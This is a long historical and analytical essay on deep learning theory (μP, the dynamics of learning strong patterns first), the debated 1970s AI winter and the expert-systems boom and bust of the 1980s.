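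The fourth line is that theorists have begun to understand hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training. Normally the best learning rate changes as a network gets wider, so a rate that works on a small model fails on a large one. Maximal update parameterization, or μP, uses the infinite-width analysis to rescale the settings so that the best rate stays almost the same. A developer can then tune a small model and reuse its settings on a large one. Simon compares this to testing a scale model of a bridge, which is informative only if the engineers know how stresses change with size.

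Finally, different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures when started from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations also grow more similar to those of vision models. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it, so this is probably the least secure of the five.

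They set seven aims for the finished theory. It should start from the basic description of how a network trains, make exact mathematical statements, and pass experimental tests. It should cover training, internal features and final weights in one picture, and be simple enough to give insight. It should also be useful to engineers, and its authors should be humble about where it stops working. Usefulness is currently the most demanding aim, because it includes greatly reducing hyperparameter tuning, predicting which data to train on and supporting safety work.

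The largest departure from classical theory is the move from worst-case guarantees to average-case predictions. The generalization bound had to hold for every source of data, including random labels, which made it useless. Researchers in learning mechanics instead try to predict what will typically happen when a particular kind of network trains on data with a particular structure. Physicists similarly predict the pressure of a gas without ruling out the extremely unlikely event that all the molecules gather in one corner. However, a good average-case prediction provides no guarantee about unusual cases, which may be the ones that worry a safety engineer.

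### Why a network learns strong patterns first

Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli solved the standard example in 2014. Their network has two layers of weights and no other operations, so its output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*. Like a perceptron, it can represent only straight-line relationships, but how it learns is still interesting because the two layers multiply each other.

Suppose the data describe living things. The strongest pattern might separate plants from animals, and a weaker one might separate canaries from robins. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the starting weights line up with these patterns, the network learns each pattern independently. Let *s* be a pattern's strength in the data, and let *a* and *b* be the weights that carry it in the two layers. The network's version of the pattern has strength *u* = *ab*, and the loss for that pattern is ½(*s*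 − *ab*)². Moving smoothly downhill on this loss means that

d*a*/d*t* = *b*(*s* − *ab*) and d*b*/d*t* = *a*(*s* − *ab*).

Each weight grows in proportion to the other. If they start equal, they stay equal, and the product obeys

d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*).

This is the equation for a population that grows exponentially and then levels off. While *u* is small it grows at the rate 2*s*, so a strong pattern compounds faster. Starting from *u*₀, the solution is

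*u*(*t*) = *s* / [1 + (*s*/*u*₀ − 1)e^(−2*st*)].

With *u*₀ = 0.001, a pattern of strength 4 and a pattern of strength 1 develop as follows:

| Time | Share learned, strength 4 | Share learned, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 0.7% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 5% |
| 3.5 | over 99.9% | 52% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 96% |

The network has almost finished learning to tell plants from animals before it makes much progress on telling canaries from robins. This happens because the network has a second layer. With only one layer, the equation would be d*u*/d*t* = *s* − *u*, and both patterns, starting from zero, would be half learned at the same time, *t* = 0.69.

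This suggests a possible answer to the random-label puzzle. If real structure in the data is strong and noise is weak, a network that learns strong patterns first will learn the structure before it starts to memorise. Researchers have also seen ordinary networks learn simpler functions before complicated ones. The explanation remains tentative because the exact solution requires artificial data and carefully chosen starting weights, and there is no general theory of networks that are both deep and able to learn curved boundaries.

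### Steam engines and thermodynamics

LeCun used the steam engine to defend a field without much theory, and Simon and colleagues use it to argue that theory will come. In the 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland argued that people needed a science of steam engines to prevent disasters and will need one for AI too.

History supports LeCun's claim that some inventions came before the theory that explains them. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. But such examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because in other cases the theory came first. Radio came before information theory, as LeCun says, but after James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which predicted radio waves before anyone had produced them on purpose.

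Carnot's theory also differed in kind from what learning mechanics is meant to provide. He argued that an engine's operating temperatures set a limit on its efficiency that no design can exceed. That limit is closer in form to a classical guarantee than to an average-case prediction, except that engineers could use it. Learning mechanics has no comparable limit yet. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel set out to design an engine from Carnot's principles, so in this case theory did eventually lead to a new machine, although the full path from engine to theory to new engine took about 180 years.

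Cryptography may be a more encouraging precedent. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a theorist's comment on the dispute, compares cryptography before Claude Shannon, and before Diffie and Hellman's work on public keys, to alchemy. Within a few decades, theory had changed what practitioners could build.

I find LeCun's other comparison, with fluids, more apt than the steam engine. Early engine builders did not know the laws of heat, whereas people can write down the equations that govern neural networks, as they can for fluids, but the results are very complicated. Nobody can calculate the path of every swirl in a pipe, but engineers can predict whether the flow will be turbulent from the Reynolds number, which combines the fluid's speed, density and viscosity with the pipe's diameter. Simon and colleagues hope to find similar quantities for training, and μP is the best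 example so far. If the comparison with fluids is right, theory will give engineers reliable rules for particular decisions, and they will go on testing everything else.

### Contact with frontier models

The strongest criticism is that little of this has reached the people who train the largest language models. A sceptical reviewer of the 2026 paper talked to such engineers and found that academic theory had mostly not helped them, with μP the notable exception. In the discussion below *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, the same reviewer complained that learning mechanics had "dropped the level of ambition so much as to be uninteresting". Physicists of the 1930s knew what the sun was made of and how it produced energy, even though they could not predict everything about it. Deep learning theorists, by comparison, have statistical regularities such as scaling laws and only the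 beginnings of an account of how training produces a capable system.

Three days after the review, the writer softened this criticism in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The writer had learned from older papers that μP grew out of years of work on how signals travel through very wide random networks, rather than from one person's isolated brilliance. Its predictions also held up in practice. The writer still thinks nobody has explained why large networks generalize.

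Simon says that developers used μP heavily in the GPT-4 and GPT-5 period and that its ideas are now part of how they scale up models. This is a real use of theory in frontier models, but μP is one technique, and the reviewer notes that one can also derive it from a simple toy model. Simon and colleagues also count scaling laws as a practical success of theory. That is generous, since researchers found those laws by measurement and still lack a theory of them. A few training algorithms motivated by theory are better evidence of practical success.

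Simon and colleagues answer several common objections. Some people say that decades of effort should already have produced a theory. They reply that deep learning has worked well only recently, that some of the facts to explain appeared only in very large models, and that most sciences took decades. They concede that language models are far beyond current theory and will remain so for a long time, but think partial theories can be useful meanwhile. To critics who say that a model's behaviour is what matters, they reply that networks can be studied as physics, as biology or as psychology, and that each level needs the others. Other critics want a theory of data instead of a theory of training. Simon and colleagues agree that the field needs both, but they have little to offer on data so far.

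Another objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think breakthroughs are more likely to come from experts working with AI, at least for a transitional period. They also think people who oversee AI will need a theory they can understand. The second point is stronger, because the transitional period could be short if Pachocki's forecast for 2027 is right.

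Some people who want a theory favor a different approach. *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* argues that classical theory has the wrong assumptions, limits, metrics and aims. It proposes building on singular learning theory, which studies how the geometry of a model's possible weights affects what the model learns. Hoogland works in this tradition. Simon and colleagues regard its researchers as allies who use different tools.

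### A return or a new kind of work

Learning mechanics is mostly a new kind of work. Researchers in learning mechanics try to predict what a network will do and test the prediction by experiment, whereas classical theorists tried to prove a limit on how badly a learner could do. These goals are separate enough that someone could fully achieve either one without making progress on the other.

The recent theory descends partly from work in the 1980s, when physicists calculated the average behaviour of simple neural networks. That work ran alongside the classical theory and had much less influence on machine learning. The older mathematics still applies too, since very wide networks can behave like kernel methods. Kunin's hosts at Berkeley include Peter Bartlett, who proved some of the classical bounds for neural networks in the 1990s. The physicists' approach has since become more central,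 helped by experiments that nobody could have run in the 1980s.

This fits one step of the three-phase view rather well, because building large systems helped to cause theory by supplying puzzles, stable methods and part of the demand. The fit with the next step, in which theory yields new building blocks, is much weaker, because μP only reduces the compute needed to tune existing designs. Building also continued alongside the theory, and some of the work Simon describes takes place inside the companies that are scaling fastest.

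Nobody seems to have published a count of theory papers or theory jobs over time that would settle whether theory is growing as a share of the field. The nearest figures cover all of machine learning. Montanari (2025), in *The Mathematics of Large Machine Learning Models*, estimates that researchers submitted about 1,500 papers to the top three venues in 2008 and about 30,000 in 2024. As with Dean's preprint counts, the whole field has grown so much that a rise in the number of theory papers would not by itself show a revival.

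## Whether interest in AI collapsed in the 1970s

People who think interest in AI moves in cycles usually date the first AI winter from about 1974 to 1980. In the common account, AI researchers promised far too much in the 1960s. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, forecast in 1960 that machines would be able to do every job in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". Little of what researchers promised came true, official reviewers noticed, and the American and British governments cut off funding.

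This account usually gives three causes: a 1966 American report on machine translation, the 1973 Lighthill report in Britain, and a US law that tied military research money to military needs. All three did some damage, but to different people and at different times.

### The ALPAC report

In April 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation. These agencies had paid for machine translation for about ten years, mainly to get English versions of Russian scientific papers.

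ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text or was about to. After eight years, a project at Georgetown University still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected version took slightly longer and cost more than an ordinary human translation. The committee printed four programs' translations of the same Russian article on space biology, one of which called guinea pigs "maritime piglets". In a test with physics documents, readers of uncorrected machine output were 21% slower and had 29% lower comprehension than readers of a human translation.

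The committee also doubted that anyone needed the machines. About 500 translators had registered for work with the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. Studies suggested that scientists could learn to read Russian papers in their own field in 200 hours or less.

The Academy feared that readers would see this as an argument against all computer research on language, so ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce, wrote a statement recommending $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics. That was more than the government had been spending on machine translation, which the committee put at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks American translation research actually received closer to $12 or $13 million, because the larger figure included the committee's own expenses, work abroad and probably a good deal of computer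 equipment.

Pierce's statement did not prevent the decline of machine translation research. Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial US funding for some twenty years and convinced other scientists that the problem was hopeless. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that few American institutions still had projects. But the decline had started before the report. The projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, while Georgetown had received no funding since 1963. Others outlasted the report, including one at the University of Texas that ran until 1975.

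Machine translation did suffer a long winter, but it began about a decade too early to be the winter of 1974 to 1980. ALPAC does not seem to have damaged AI as a whole, since the military supported the field's main laboratories generously in the late 1960s.

### The Lighthill report

The timing of the Lighthill report fits a collapse of interest in the 1970s. Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, commissioned it from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids. He had no background in AI and said he had spent two months reading and consulting researchers.

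The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains Lighthill's survey of AI and several replies. Lighthill divided AI into advanced automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and a "bridge" between them that consisted mainly of building robots. He defined a robot as a device that imitates human abilities but isn't meant to replace people in any useful job. He saw some respectable progress in automation and brain modelling, despite many disappointments, but much less in the bridge. This assessment threatened the whole field, because he thought there was no reason to treat automation and brain modelling as one subject without a bridge.

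One of Lighthill's technical objections was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has ten options at every step, it has 10ⁿ possible sequences of *n* steps to search. A computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead. Lighthill argued that this effect had quickly cancelled out the benefits of faster machines for theorem-proving programs. He praised SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for discussing and rearranging simulated blocks, but did not think one success was enough.

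The report was less independent than it looked. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) uses Lighthill's papers to show that the Council had given him a preliminary steer, which the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls "quite a strong steer". Haigh goes further in Communications of the ACM, writing that the Council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford and was one of the report's critics, described a more ordinary purpose. His *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* says the report was meant to help the Council decide on requests for AI funding.

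These explanations are compatible, since a general review could also help to settle an argument about one laboratory. James Fleck, whose 1982 study Agar cites, thought that Edinburgh's publicity and its emphasis on research over teaching had also annoyed nearby departments with heavy teaching loads. But Lighthill may not have needed much persuading, because according to Agar he believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems.

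If the Council's main concern was one laboratory, the report is weak evidence that interest in AI was falling. Lighthill explains in the first sentence that the Council was receiving an increasing number of applications for AI research, which suggests the opposite. British scientists wanted to do more AI research, but funders were having doubts.

An introduction to an online copy of the report describes those doubts as a "massive loss of confidence" among the British academic establishment that lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but nobody tried to start another major programme until September 1982. That year Lighthill claimed in a letter that AI at Edinburgh had flourished after his report, once the university had sidelined Michie. He was not a neutral judge, and a review by Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer in the same year recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's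 staff and facilities. These sources don't show how much British AI funding fell, but the case for a general AI winter in the 1970s is strongest in Britain.

### The law on military research

Haigh dates the US law, known as the Mansfield Amendment, to 1973, but Congress passed it in November 1969. Section 203 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (1969) barred the Defense Department from using the act's funds for research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The amendment is named after Senator Mike Mansfield, who thought the department should leave basic research to civilian agencies.

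The restriction covered the whole department, not just ARPA. Roland (2002) writes in *Strategic Computing* that Congress repealed it the following year, though the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply. *Public Law 91-441* (U.S. Congress, 1970) used a looser test in its rules on contractors' independent research, a "potential relationship" to a military function. In 1972 Congress renamed ARPA as DARPA, adding "Defense" as a reminder of the agency's purpose.

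At first the law mostly changed how officials described AI. Lawrence Roberts, who ran the agency's computing office, recalled that it had to produce more paperwork and mix more development into its research. Its submissions to Congress emphasized AI's possible uses and played down the theory.

The harder change came in 1975, when George Heilmeier took over DARPA. He asked what was new in every proposal, how to measure its success and what the intermediate tests would be. He rejected many AI programmes as too unfocused and cut speech research drastically when it missed its targets. But he also funded projects he considered useful, such as a simulated naval command centre and special computers for Lisp, the main programming language of AI.

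### What happened to DARPA's money

The available figures cover either computing or DARPA as a whole, and AI was only part of each. Roland reports that Heilmeier held the computing office's total budget flat from 1975 to 1977. If that means flat in cash terms, inflation of about 6% a year reduced what the budget could buy by roughly a tenth. Basic research made up about 60% of the office's spending at the start of the 1970s and 42% in the 1980 budget. A later director told Congress that DARPA's total funding, adjusted for inflation, had fallen steadily from 1970 to 1976.

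The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) gives the most direct account of the laboratories' funding. It says that DARPA's AI money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "even diminish much", although officials demanded more reports and more tangible results. Its case study drew partly on interviews with leaders of AI research centres, who had little reason to play down a cut. However, it gives no yearly sums to support the statement, and its table of federal spending on AI starts in 1984.

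SRI, which had built the robot Shakey, did suffer, because DARPA moved money out of robotics. The National Research Council traces this partly to Lighthill's report, which led the Defense Department to set up its own panel on AI, whose doubts influenced Heilmeier. Haigh considers it unclear whether an attack on one British laboratory caused cuts elsewhere. Roland's account of Vietnam, Watergate and a hostile Congress suggests that Heilmeier would have demanded results anyway.

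These accounts are consistent if the main laboratories kept most of their income but lost much of their freedom to choose how to spend it. Roland titles the section on these years "AI Autumn".

### Membership, meetings and printed mentions

Most people interested in AI never had ARPA money, so Haigh looked for evidence about the wider community. Haigh found that the ACM's AI group, SIGART, had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978 it had 3,500. Membership grew by about 23% a year in what should have been the worst years of the winter, compared with about 19% a year beforehand.

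Computing in general was also growing, but much more slowly. ACM membership rose by less than half between 1969 and 1978. By 1978 one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART, and these figures imply that at most about one in forty did in 1969.

The main international AI conference had nearly 1,000 registrants in 1977. That is a large number for a field said to be collapsing, though one year's attendance cannot show a trend.

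Mentions of "artificial intelligence" in Google's collection of books also rose steadily from 1970 to 1980, while mentions of "cybernetics" and "automata" fell sharply. The only pause came in the mid-1960s, which people usually describe as a golden age for AI. Books lag behind events, so the rise in the 1970s could partly reflect enthusiasm from the previous decade. But if the lag is about ten years, a collapse after 1974 should have reduced mentions in the mid-1980s, and they surged instead. The expert-systems boom could have hidden a dip by then, so the word counts support Haigh but are not conclusive.

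### Textbooks and the curriculum

AI was also becoming an ordinary university subject. The ACM's recommendations of 1978 and 1988, which Haigh describes in Communications of the ACM, fill in the steps between those of 1968 and 1991:

| Year | Place of AI |
|---|---|
| 1968 | One of 22 courses, recommended only for master's students and for undergraduates concentrating on theory |
| 1978 | An elective on basic concepts and techniques, with Lisp also covered in a core course |
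| 1988 | With robotics, one of nine core areas of the subject |
| 1991 | With robotics, one of ten areas for all students, with nine lecture hours |

Only the change from 1968 to 1978 bears directly on the supposed winter, and it was modest. AI's large promotion came in 1988, after the commercial boom in expert systems. Committees also respond slowly, and universities did not necessarily teach the recommended courses. Still, if interest in AI had collapsed, the 1978 committee could easily have justified dropping the subject, but it gave AI more room.

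Seven AI textbooks came out between 1971 and 1977. Publishers presumably expected students to buy them, and a lecturer far from the big laboratories could now teach a coherent course without assembling one from research papers. All eight authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford, and four worked at SRI when their books appeared, so the subject was spreading to new places in the form that a few institutions had given it.

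### Growth without more money

The main objection to Haigh's evidence is still that it does not measure money, and research in the 1970s needed large, expensive computers.

Rapid growth could even have produced a shortage of money on its own. If a field's budget stays flat while the number of researchers nearly triples, as SIGART's membership did, the money per researcher falls by almost two-thirds. This is only an illustration, since many SIGART members were not researchers and few depended on DARPA, but it shows how researchers in a rapidly growing field could feel short of money without any cuts. The rising number of applications to the British research council is consistent with this.

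AI also lost prestige. Simon, McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Allen Newell were among the first ten winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. After Simon and Newell shared the prize in 1975, no AI researcher won it for 19 years, while nine theoretical computer scientists did. Meanwhile, theorists showed that many of AI's central problems belong to a class with no known method that stays fast as the problems get larger, which gave Lighthill's point about combinatorial explosion a firmer basis. But awards come years after the work they honour, and the 19-year gap includes the boom of the early 1980s, so it is a poor guide to what people thought of AI in 1975.

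Haigh's figures are also limited because nearly all of them are American. They cannot show that AI was thriving in Britain, where the evidence suggests it was not, but they make it very hard to argue that interest in AI collapsed generally. The documented losses were mostly of money, or of freedom in spending it, and affected particular places and specialties.

### How a local loss became a general winter

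In the 1960s, ARPA funded its leading laboratories on unusually easy terms. Newell recalled that Carnegie Mellon told the agency only roughly what it would do with a grant, then did what it thought was right. Heilmeier recalled that when he began asking questions, a group of AI researchers told him his job was to give money to good people and not ask questions. To researchers used to this, having to write proposals and meet milestones could feel like a collapse even if their grants were nearly as large.

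The same people had the most influence over how others remembered the decade. At the 1977 conference, six of the nine invited papers came from Simon, Minsky, McCarthy, two of Simon's former students, and a student of one of those two. Members and graduates of the leading laboratories gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs, while a lecturer who started an AI course at a small university in 1976 probably left no published account of it.

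Haigh points out that insiders such as Nils Nilsson, Margaret Boden and Michael Wooldridge built their histories of AI around changes in government funding. Nilsson had worked at SRI, where the robotics cuts did real harm. Such a history can describe the grants accurately but give a poor picture of the many researchers and students who never had a grant.

The word "winter" came later, and by 1984 researchers were using it for a collapse they feared. When funding did collapse at the end of the 1980s, the 1970s began to look like an earlier example. Haigh thinks online summaries have done more than scholarly history to establish the idea of this first winter. He cites Wikipedia, which listed "two major winters", one of them from 1974 to 1980.

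## The expert systems boom and the collapse that followed

Interest in AI collapsed at the end of the 1980s. The boom before it had centred on expert systems, which were meant to turn scarce human expertise into software that any company could buy.

### How XCON worked

An expert system combines if-then rules with an "inference engine", a general program that applies them to a particular case. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, gives an example of a rule from MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on antibiotics: if a patient has meningitis that may be bacterial, the stained culture showed no organisms, and the patient has serious burns, then there is some evidence that the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* is a cause.

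The system that persuaded business was XCON. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed it for the computer maker DEC, which sold its VAX-11/780 computer as a collection of parts. A typical order had about 90 of them, including cabinets, disk drives and cables, and customers often left out something essential. XCON added the missing parts and drew diagrams that told technicians where everything went. In *R1* (McDermott, 1980), which uses the program's research name, one of its rules is roughly this:

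- IF the current task is assigning devices to controllers, and a dual-port disk drive has no controller yet, and two controllers of the right type are free,
- THEN assign the drive to both, and record that each controller now supports one device.

XCON's inference engine looks for a rule whose conditions match the current state of the order, carries out the rule's action, and looks again. For example, once a rule has assigned controllers to a drive, that rule no longer matches, but the change may allow another rule to apply. In tests, XCON applied an average of 1,056 rules to each order and took two and a half minutes of computing time.

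On average, three XCON rules could follow any given rule, and a configuration took about 800 steps. A program that tried sequences blindly would have about 3^800 to search, a number with 382 digits. This is the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had complained about. XCON avoided it because its rules had such specific conditions that it hardly ever took a wrong step. Only one part of the job, arranging certain modules in order, sometimes required trial and error. The task suited this approach because DEC's engineers knew enough at each step to tell a good choice from a bad one, which experts in other fields often do not.

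McDermott began with five or six days of lessons and two manuals, and in four months wrote a version of XCON that could handle only the simplest orders. He spent the next four months showing its output to DEC's specialists. When they spotted a mistake, he found the rule responsible and corrected it or split it in two. By June 1980 XCON had 772 rules, 480 of them about configuration and the rest more general. Six experts had checked its work on 50 orders and found 12 errors in its knowledge. After McDermott fixed these, it configured all 50 correctly.

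### Why one success persuaded so many buyers

According to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, XCON was for several years the only expert system in commercial use by which companies could judge the technology. Time put XCON's savings at $25 million a year. In *Communications of the ACM*, Haigh reports that DEC boasted of saving more than $40 million a year from XCON and a related system. Both figures may be right, since they cover different systems, but DEC had an interest in reporting large savings. It sold a workstation for AI programs, and in 1984 it paid $2 million for a tenth of Carnegie Group, an expert-systems company that McDermott had helped to found.

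Other companies hoped to get similar results by buying a "shell", an inference engine without any rules in it. Stanford researchers had made the first well-known one, Emycin, by removing the medical knowledge from MYCIN. After a company bought a shell, a "knowledge engineer" would interview its specialists and write down their rules. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who led this work, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a skilled professional. If he was right, almost any company with experts was a potential customer.

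### Fear of Japan and public money

In 1981 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a joint effort by government, industry and universities to make AI a reality by 1992. Feigenbaum used it to campaign for American spending. He warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and called for "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems. He had co-founded two of the companies that stood to benefit, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge. Phillips concludes that Feigenbaum's fears proved unfounded.

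In the United States, DARPA started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and promised Congress military applications, including a self-driving vehicle. Its planners assumed that existing methods for expert systems, vision and language would work on a large scale once computers were powerful enough, and they also funded faster computers. DARPA was betting that research had reached the phase of building systems from existing methods.

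Britain's Alvey programme, which also began in 1983, ended the long lull in large AI programmes that followed the Lighthill report. But it covered chip design and software engineering as well as knowledge-based systems, so its total budget is a poor measure of interest in AI. The European Community set up a similar programme, ESPRIT.

The most ambitious project was Cyc. Its leader, Doug Lenat, wanted to give a program enough everyday knowledge that it could learn the rest by reading. He estimated that it would first take about 2,000 person-years to write down an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, an American industrial consortium set up to counter Japan, supported him. Haigh says Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million, but these figures are so large that they may include the consortium's other projects.

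Haigh compares this spending with earlier funding for AI research that was motivated by fear of the Soviet Union. The comparison matters for the claim that interest moves in cycles, because foreign rivalry is a cause from outside AI. Japan's plans would have alarmed American politicians even without AI's disappointments in the 1970s.

### Companies, Lisp machines and forecasts

Senator cites typical estimates of about $1 billion for commercial investment in expert systems in 1985. By 1986, four software companies that the press called the "Gang of Four" (Carnegie Group, IntelliCorp, Teknowledge and Inference) had raised a total of $72 million, much of it from large companies such as General Motors, Ford and Boeing.

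Other companies sold computers designed to run programs written in the Lisp language. These programs needed a lot of memory and ran badly on the shared computers of the 1970s, so researchers at MIT designed a machine for Lisp. In 1980 some of them left to join two rival companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. Lisp Machines Inc. sold about a dozen machines in its first year for $100,000 each. By 1986 the market for Lisp machines was worth $200 million, and Symbolics had 58% of it.

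Sales of expert systems were much smaller, only $74 million in 1985. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the billion dollars of investment included what companies spent on systems for their own use, but they suggest that people were investing mainly in future sales. Forecasts made in 1986 for the 1990 AI market ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion. Phillips puts actual revenue at around $400 million, so even the lowest forecast was about five times the actual figure.

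### The Dark Ages panel

Some researchers were worried well before the market turned. In 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel at its annual conference, which the association's magazine printed as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). The chairman was Drew McDermott of Yale. He described a worst case for the next five years that "some" people were already calling the "AI Winter", a name modelled on nuclear winter. So the panel did not invent the term, but it brought the term into public debate. McDermott did not expect the worst case to happen, or even a milder version of it. This is how his scenario compares with what followed:

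| McDermott's worst case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles fail | DARPA gave up the vehicle at the end of 1987 and shifted its attention to high-performance computing, though speech recognition had gone well |
| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere and Japan's government leaves computing | The project missed some of its goals, but Japan kept funding computing |
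| Every startup fails | Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987, but all of the Gang of Four survived in some form until at least 1999 |
| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and other large companies lose interest | AI groups inside companies lost status and resources, though Texas Instruments joined a new expert-systems project in 1990 |
| Nobody can get money for AI | Grants became harder to get |
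| Everybody renames their projects | Many people did |

The milder version that McDermott had also thought unlikely is a fair description of the result.

The other speakers disagreed about what would cause a winter. Roger Schank of Yale thought that press exaggeration was irrelevant and that big business was the danger. Large companies were setting up AI groups, but there weren't enough trained people to staff them, so many members had only read a book on the subject. He expected that when these groups failed to deliver, company presidents would complain to senior officials at the Defense Department. He also worried that researchers were leaving science to build products. A DARPA representative had told him that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on.

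John McDermott, XCON's creator, doubted that disappointment would drive funders away. He expected that customers would become better informed when they found that their systems made mistakes, and that they would stay as long as a reasonable number of projects succeeded. An audience member then asked for successful expert systems other than XCON, which was "fast becoming ancient history". McDermott named several, but he did not know how heavily companies used the ones outside DEC or how much money those systems saved.

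Ron Ohlander of DARPA forecast a shake-out among companies but steady or rising government funding. When a questioner reminded him that DARPA had sharply cut speech research in the 1970s, he put the chances of a repeat at "nil". He was right about the companies, but DARPA abandoned its vehicle about three years later. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University hoped for an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink instead of bursting. Mitchell Waldrop of the journal *Science* pointed out that both the public's fears of computers and its hopes for them were exaggerated.

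I think a mathematician in the audience gave the best explanation of how a boom can cause a bust. In the early 1960s, universities could not produce mathematicians fast enough, so many students started doctorates. By the late 1960s, there were too many graduates for the jobs available. Schank said that the time needed for a doctorate in his laboratory had risen from three or four years to five or six. A student attracted by the boom who started in 1984 would therefore have finished in about 1990, when the jobs were disappearing. A long delay between deciding to train and looking for work is enough to cause this kind of bust, even if nobody makes false promises.

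### Why the market collapsed

XCON itself still performed well but became increasingly difficult to maintain. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that it had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or some 60 a week. DEC designed a new programming language for XCON's successor.

Each rule applies whenever its conditions match. This made rules easy to write, but it also meant that a new rule could take effect in a situation its writer never thought of, or stop an older rule from applying. The 772 rules of 1980 form about 298,000 pairs, while 6,200 rules form about 19 million. In most pairs the two rules never affect each other, but someone has to find the pairs in which they do.

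Companies bought expert systems to depend less on scarce experts, but they needed specialists to maintain the systems, and those were scarce too. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its internal expert systems. Even at $200,000 a year each, which is probably too high for the time, they would have cost about $12 million a year. DEC could easily justify that expense if the systems really saved it $40 million. A company with a smaller problem to solve could not, and it had to hire from the same small pool of specialists, whose wages the boom had driven up.

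Expert systems were also "brittle": they gave unreliable answers to cases at or beyond the edge of their rules. They could not learn when the world changed. Many automated too little of a job to save much. Senator gives the example of medical diagnosis, which takes up only a small part of a doctor's time, so even a program that does it well saves little. Shells sold poorly because the main cost was collecting the knowledge to put in them. Carnegie Group got 90% of its 1986 revenue from software written for particular clients, so it was more like a consulting firm than a product company.

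Lisp machines failed mostly because ordinary workstations and personal computers kept getting faster and cheaper, and makers such as Sun could spread development costs over far more customers. Phillips judges Symbolics machines much more productive than Sun's, but they cost about twice as much. The price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, and by 1987 nearly everyone who wanted one had one. Lisp machines would probably have failed even if expert systems had succeeded.

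Military funding cuts worsened the collapse but came too late to have started it. Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy in April 1987, several months before DARPA gave up its autonomous vehicle project. Carnegie Group did not lose its defence business, which made up 40% of its revenue, until 1992.

### The comparison with relational databases

Haigh contrasts the collapse of expert systems with the success of relational databases, which businesses began to adopt at about the same time. A relational database stores information in tables and lets a user ask for, say, all unpaid orders from Ohio without specifying how to search for them. Researchers in both fields began with bold ideas that others considered impractical, built impressive prototypes, won Turing Awards and founded companies close to universities. But database companies thrived, and the best known, Oracle, became one of the most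 successful businesses in the world.

Haigh attributes the difference to the skills customers needed, since most companies struggled to develop the expertise to use expert systems well. I would add that a company buying a database already had the orders, customers and accounts to put in it, whereas a company buying a shell first had to extract knowledge that existed only in people's heads. The comparison also suggests that hype alone does not bring a technology down. Buyers of expert systems were disappointed because the systems were expensive to fill and maintain, which more modest advertising would not have changed.

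Database companies eventually took over some of the technology too. Senator notes that rule processing became a feature of Oracle and other database systems, which made sense because large companies' databases held the facts the rules needed.

### How far interest fell

The clearest dates for the collapse come from conference attendance, which fell from 1986 until about 1999 in Haigh's account. The 1986 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence drew about 5,100 people, according to *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits*, but it was also a trade fair with 110 exhibitors. Schank had already complained in 1984 that the conference had become a show for investors. Some of the people who later stayed away had come to buy and sell, so research probably declined less than attendance did.

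In Google's collection of books, the term "expert systems" peaked in the late 1980s, when it was as common as "artificial intelligence", and then declined faster. By 2010, "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often as at its peak and was still declining. Renaming accounts for part of the decline. At the 1984 panel, a man from a large company said his group was already replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and trying to drop the term "AI".

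Feigenbaum and Raj Reddy, a specialist in speech recognition, won the Turing Award in 1994, and no one in AI won it again until 2011. The award dates are a poor guide to when good work was being done. Feigenbaum won for expert systems several years after their market had collapsed, and the 2011 winner, Judea Pearl, had published his most important book on AI in 1988, as the AI winter was beginning.

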